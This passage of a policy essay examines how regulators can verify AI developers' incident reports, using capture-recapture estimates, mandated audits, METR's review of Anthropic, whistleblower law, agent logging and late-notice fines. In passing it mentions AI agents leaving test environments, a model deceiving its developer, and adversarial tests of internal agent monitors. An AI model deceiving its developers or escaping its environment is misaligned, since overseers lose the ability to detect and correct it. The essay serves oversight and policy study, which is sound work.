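The state's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a rival's lawyers might advise it to publish only what the law requires. Denmark's experience in 1998 makes this plausible. The rival would probably drop voluntary accounts of misaligned behaviour first, because doing so carries no direct penalty.

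But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and the company had told investigators of far more incidents than it had published. A different lawyer could conclude that partial disclosure is dangerous and that a company should publish the full count. Disclosure may also have helped OpenAI in ways outsiders can't see, for example by persuading officials to negotiate first.

California's Attorney General could influence which lesson developers draw by following the EPA's example and promising to seek lower penalties when a developer finds an incident itself, reports it on time and fixes the cause. The Hugging Face attack would not have qualified, because the victim detected it and went public first. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in itself, but its report probably would not have counted as on time, given how long the company took to tell Australia.

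## How can a regulator check that reports are complete and true?

Legal protection may bring in more reports, but a regulator still needs a way to find out how many are missing and whether the ones on file are accurate. That requires information the developer didn't choose to send. Victims, outside auditors, employees and the developer's own logs can provide some of it.

### What a count of reports can't show

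If a developer files 10 incident reports one year and 40 the next, its models may have become more dangerous, customers may have used them four times as much, or the company may have become better at finding incidents or more willing to report them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the same influences on any count of AI incidents: the rate of harm for a given amount of use, the amount of use, and how likely people are to notice and report the harm. OpenAI had published 27 incidents but described more than 80 to investigators, a difference that reflects how much it disclosed more than how its models behaved.

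Usage is the easiest of these to correct for. If developer A reports 40 incidents from 2 billion agent decisions and developer B reports 10 from 100 million, A has four times as many reports, but B's rate per decision is five times A's. No state form has a field for usage. Developers could easily supply the figure, since some already collect it. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Regulators would have to define a "decision" so that companies count the same thing.

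California already collects collision reports from companies testing driverless cars and records the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared the official collision reports with 75 incidents that a public database had gathered from the press between 2014 and 2025. They concluded that statistical corrections to press-based counts were not enough to judge the risk, and recommended that a panel of experts interpret the data. The panel would place each type of incident in a stage, such as rare, rapidly expanding or persistent. The lowest stage, "no evidenced occurrence", would also accurately describe a year in which California received no reports.

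Publishing a total without context can quickly mislead people. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post on deepfake fraud that a newspaper headline called a "study" four days later. When California publishes its first summary of critical safety incidents in 2027, it should explain why the total might be high or low.

### Matching two lists

Victims, security firms, cloud providers and police all come across AI incidents. A regulator can collect their accounts and compare them with the developers' reports. An incident that appears only in the outside accounts is a lead, and an official can phone the developer to ask about it.

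A regulator can also use the overlap to estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year. Outside sources independently find 20, and 8 of those are among the 40. Developers therefore reported 8 of the 20 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is

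N = (40 × 20) / 8 = 100

The two lists together contain 52 different incidents, so about 48 are on neither list.

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
- Officials recognize when two reports describe the same event.
- Being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other.
- Different kinds of incident have similar chances of being found.

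Well-known cases are likely to break the third assumption, making the estimated total too low and the reporting rate too high. Outsiders learn about these cases from the news, and developers report them because they are already public. Suppose six of the eight shared incidents were well known. Without them, developers reported 34 incidents, outsiders found 14, and two were on both lists. That gives an estimate of 238 incidents, or 244 with the six added back, so developers would have reported only 16% of incidents.

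Missed matches have the opposite effect. If officials failed to recognize two shared incidents, the true overlap would be 10 and the estimate should be 80. Such mistakes are more likely when a report leaves out the date or the model's name.

The estimate is also imprecise because the numbers are small. Even if every assumption held, a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 55 to 135 incidents, so the reporting rate could be between about 30% and 70%. That is precise enough to show that reports are missing, but not to compare two developers or tell whether reporting improved from one year to the next.

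Officials should wait before comparing the lists, because incidents in the driverless-car data took an average of 170 days to be reported. They should also leave out incidents that no outsider could have seen, such as a model deceiving its developer during internal work. The method can't estimate how many of those are missing.

### Audits in Illinois and California

The inspectors who studied US hospitals didn't need a second list, because they read patients' records themselves. An auditor could similarly read an AI developer's logs. It would be better to start with the cases the company's monitoring has flagged, because reportable incidents are extremely rare among billions of agent runs and a random sample would probably contain none. Anthropic sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today. An auditor could read 200 of the roughly 2,600 cases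 from a year and check whether the company made the right decision about reporting each one.

Illinois will be the first state to require audits, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

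It is less clear how far the audit extends to incident reports. Skadden says it covers the developer's compliance with the act's obligations, but DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, says it covers the section on frontier AI frameworks. On the narrower reading, an auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedure for identifying and responding to incidents, but not necessarily whether it had filed every required report. Illinois could settle this by stating that auditors should test a sample of reporting decisions.

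California has instead started by regulating the auditors. Governor Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. According to the California Senate, SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for independent organizations that assess AI models, with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and requires anyone who offers or conducts AI audits to join it, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

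Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. The state's November recommendations would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, Random Lengths News reported. Having approved auditors ready would make such a rule easier to introduce, but until one exists, a developer with something to hide can decline to be assessed.

### METR's review of Anthropic

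METR's recent work at Anthropic is the best example of what an outside review can find. Anthropic has set itself a threshold for AI research: its models cross the line when they speed up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. Crossing it is supposed to bring stronger security and closer monitoring. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated the factor from the company's private data and got 1.97, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

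Anthropic's statement was consistent with METR's figure, but it did not show how close the company was to its threshold, which readers most needed to know. A factor of 1.2 would have been far from the threshold, while 1.97 was almost at it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

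METR's own figures are uncertain. Its best estimate for October was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Within days of METR's publication, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could only say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. As a result, nobody outside the two organizations can settle a disagreement about METR's conclusion. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the published test scores showed progress only about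 1.4 times as fast, because one model had benefited from a much larger training run. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason not to publish them, but a regulator could read the full version in confidence and then state publicly whether it supports the summary.

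The number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a company has been. Two weeks earlier, METR had published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal version of the risk report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". The later review had far more redactions because METR had been given much more material to examine.

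METR was also there by invitation. It accepts no payment from AI companies, but it uses the model access and computing credits they provide. A company that disliked its findings could decide not to invite it back. Illinois's auditors will have a legal right to see documents, which should make them harder to shut out. But developers will choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may still worry about losing a client.

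### Employees who know more than the report

Some incidents leave no trace outside the company, so officials may never learn that a report is missing or false unless an employee tells them. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety testing team would qualify, but an engineer who maintains servers and happens to see that agents have left their test environment might not. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

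To be protected, the employee must also reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An OpenAI employee who thought the company should have disclosed the German wiki takeover would have struggled to meet either test. California's general whistleblower law protects more workers, but generally only when they report a suspected violation of some law.

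Illinois also requires an anonymous internal process, while New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York will therefore have a dedicated AI office and a 72-hour deadline, but its act gives no special protection to the people most likely to know when a company misses that deadline.

Whistleblowers can make much smaller penalties effective. If a good whistleblower channel raised the chance of exposure from 1% to 30%, the penalty needed in the earlier example of a $20 million incident would fall from about $2 billion to about $47 million. That is still far above the state maximums, so larger fines are needed too. The simplest improvement would be to protect all staff, contractors and outside testers who report a missing or false filing.

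### Monitoring and logs

Employees can't report an incident that nobody at the company has noticed. Between May 2025 and April 2026, some of the traffic that Anthropic's outside contractors used to collect human ratings of its models did not pass through the filters meant to catch dangerous biological requests, and Anthropic didn't notice for about eleven months. The gap involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, a Spanish-language news report from San Juan 8.

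Anthropic still had the records, so it could run the checks afterwards. It found 1,197 potentially worrying conversations, about one in 111,000. It then manually reviewed the outside cases that weren't deliberate tests of its defences, and said none clearly gave anyone significant help toward a chemical or biological threat. If the company had deleted the records, neither it nor a regulator could have checked this.

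The state laws require large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but set no minimum standard for monitoring or for keeping agents' logs. A useful rule would require developers to log what each agent did, which tools and permissions it had, and when anyone changed its safeguards. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging users' data raises privacy concerns, and that existing memory systems for AI agents may not record enough to reconstruct an incident. Lawmakers could start with developers' own agents that work on internal tasks, where the privacy problem is smaller.

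A regulator also needs to know whether the monitoring works. It can test this by staging harmless violations and counting how many the system catches. METR says on its website that it has already run adversarial tests of the internal agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI.

These tests would also help explain a low reporting rate. Suppose the matched lists show that developers reported 40% of incidents, and staged tests show that their monitoring catches about 60%. Developers are then reporting roughly two-thirds of the incidents they detect. Fines and whistleblowers might help with the third they detect but don't report, but only better monitoring would find the roughly 40% of all incidents that they never detect.

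An auditor would have to check a sample of the alerts. Anthropic's online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August, or more than 21,000 that month. Sidhu and colleagues note that high alert volumes already create considerable work for reviewers.

### Fines for late notice

New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, already enforces a 72-hour deadline for reporting cyberattacks. The department fined eight car insurers a total of $19 million after attackers used online quotation tools to obtain driving licence numbers and dates of birth, according to the law firm Wiley's *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*. The average fine, about $2.4 million, is more than twice the RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation. The fines were for several failings, including weak security, so they don't show how large a fine for late notice alone would be.

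Wiley adds that a late report can lead the department to audit a company more widely, which an AI developer would probably fear more than a $1 million fine. The cybersecurity deadline starts when a company determines that a reportable incident has occurred, and Wiley advises clients to define that moment precisely. The RAISE Act makes delay harder because its deadline can also start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

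Regulators should fine companies only for the time between learning of an incident and reporting it, so that a company has no reason to avoid searching its old logs. If the Medicare break-in had been reportable in New York, OpenAI's notice would have arrived 26 days late. At a hypothetical rate of $100,000 a day, the fine would be $2.6 million. But the fine would reach the $1 million maximum after 10 days, and from then on the company would save nothing by reporting sooner unless each day counted as a new violation.

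### Feedback, and what the checks cost

Regulators should tell developers what they find when they check reports. A short quarterly letter could list the incidents regulators learned about from other sources and couldn't match to a report, the fields the developer left blank, and the cases it misclassified. A developer that had misunderstood a definition could then correct its next reports, and one that had hidden an incident would learn that regulators knew about it.

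Feedback shouldn't reward developers for the number of reports they file. The AI Incident Database encourages volunteers with a leaderboard of people who submit reports, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A similar ranking of developers would give them a reason to file trivial cases.

The table gives rough yearly costs for a large developer, using the rate of $500 an hour applied earlier to reporting work. The hours are assumptions, based where possible on the figures above.

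| Check | Work for the developer | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Matching reports | Answering questions about 12 unmatched incidents, at 7.5 hours each | $45,000 |
| Outside review | 15 one-hour interviews, and two researchers spending half their time on it for 11 weeks | $228,000, plus any auditor's fee |
| Whistleblower channel | Investigating complaints and updating the people who made them | Depends on the number of complaints |
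| Monitoring and logs | Reviewing 50 high-priority cases a week, at an hour each | $1.3 million, plus computing and storage |
| Fines for late notice | None if reports are on time | None if reports are on time |

The outside review is modelled on METR's work at Anthropic. Two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers met METR frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Their time is probably worth much more than $500 an hour to Anthropic, because few people could replace them. An auditor checking a sample of reporting decisions would need less of their time.

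Monitoring is the most expensive item in the table, but for a company that already monitors its agents well, the outside review would probably be the largest new cost.
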